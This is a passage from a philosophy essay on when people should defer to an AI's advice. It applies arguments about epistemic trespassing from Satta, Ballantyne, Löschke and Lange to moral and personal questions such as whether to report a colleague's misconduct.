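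One of Satta's inferences also does not carry over to AI. A lawyer's choice of a trespasser as a witness may be a sign that no proper expert would testify. But people consult an AI because it is cheap and always available, so their choice is not evidence of what experts would have said.

### Moral and personal advice

A reader of Pauling's book could in principle have asked a doctor, but it is much less clear whom to ask about reporting a colleague. Philosophers, priests and therapists could all claim some expertise, and Smith's objection that a group shouldn't judge its own competence is hard to answer when nobody can test the results.

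This removes one reason for discounting an AI's advice. In the earlier calculation, the brilliant outsider did badly against a specialist but well against a random layperson. If there are no specialists in how to treat a colleague, perhaps an AI that is brilliant at mathematics is a better adviser than the average friend. That depends on a positive correlation between mathematical ability and moral judgment, which nobody can measure without agreed answers to moral questions. The AI therefore can't look up its reliability, and neither could Ballantyne's metaphysician.

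Most personal questions are hybridized, though, and some of their parts do have experts. An employment lawyer can check an AI's answer about whether the law protects people who report misconduct, but no expert can check its answer about whether loyalty to a friend should outweigh the harm. An AI could separate the two questions by making the kind of conditional claim that Ballantyne recommends to trespassers, such as "If the misconduct is serious and the law protects you, there is a strong case for reporting it." The user can then take the legal point to a lawyer and weigh the moral argument on its merits, which requires much less deference than accepting a verdict. This is close to what Löschke means by a credible provider of reasons. The user could still be misled, because a fluent AI can make a weak case sound strong.

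Lange's condition about reasons that the AI didn't consider will also nearly always apply. The user knows how the colleague behaved last year, what the manager is like and how much they themselves can risk losing. They can tell the AI these facts, as Lange suggests, but it will still have only their side of the story. A friend who has met the colleague may notice what the user left out.
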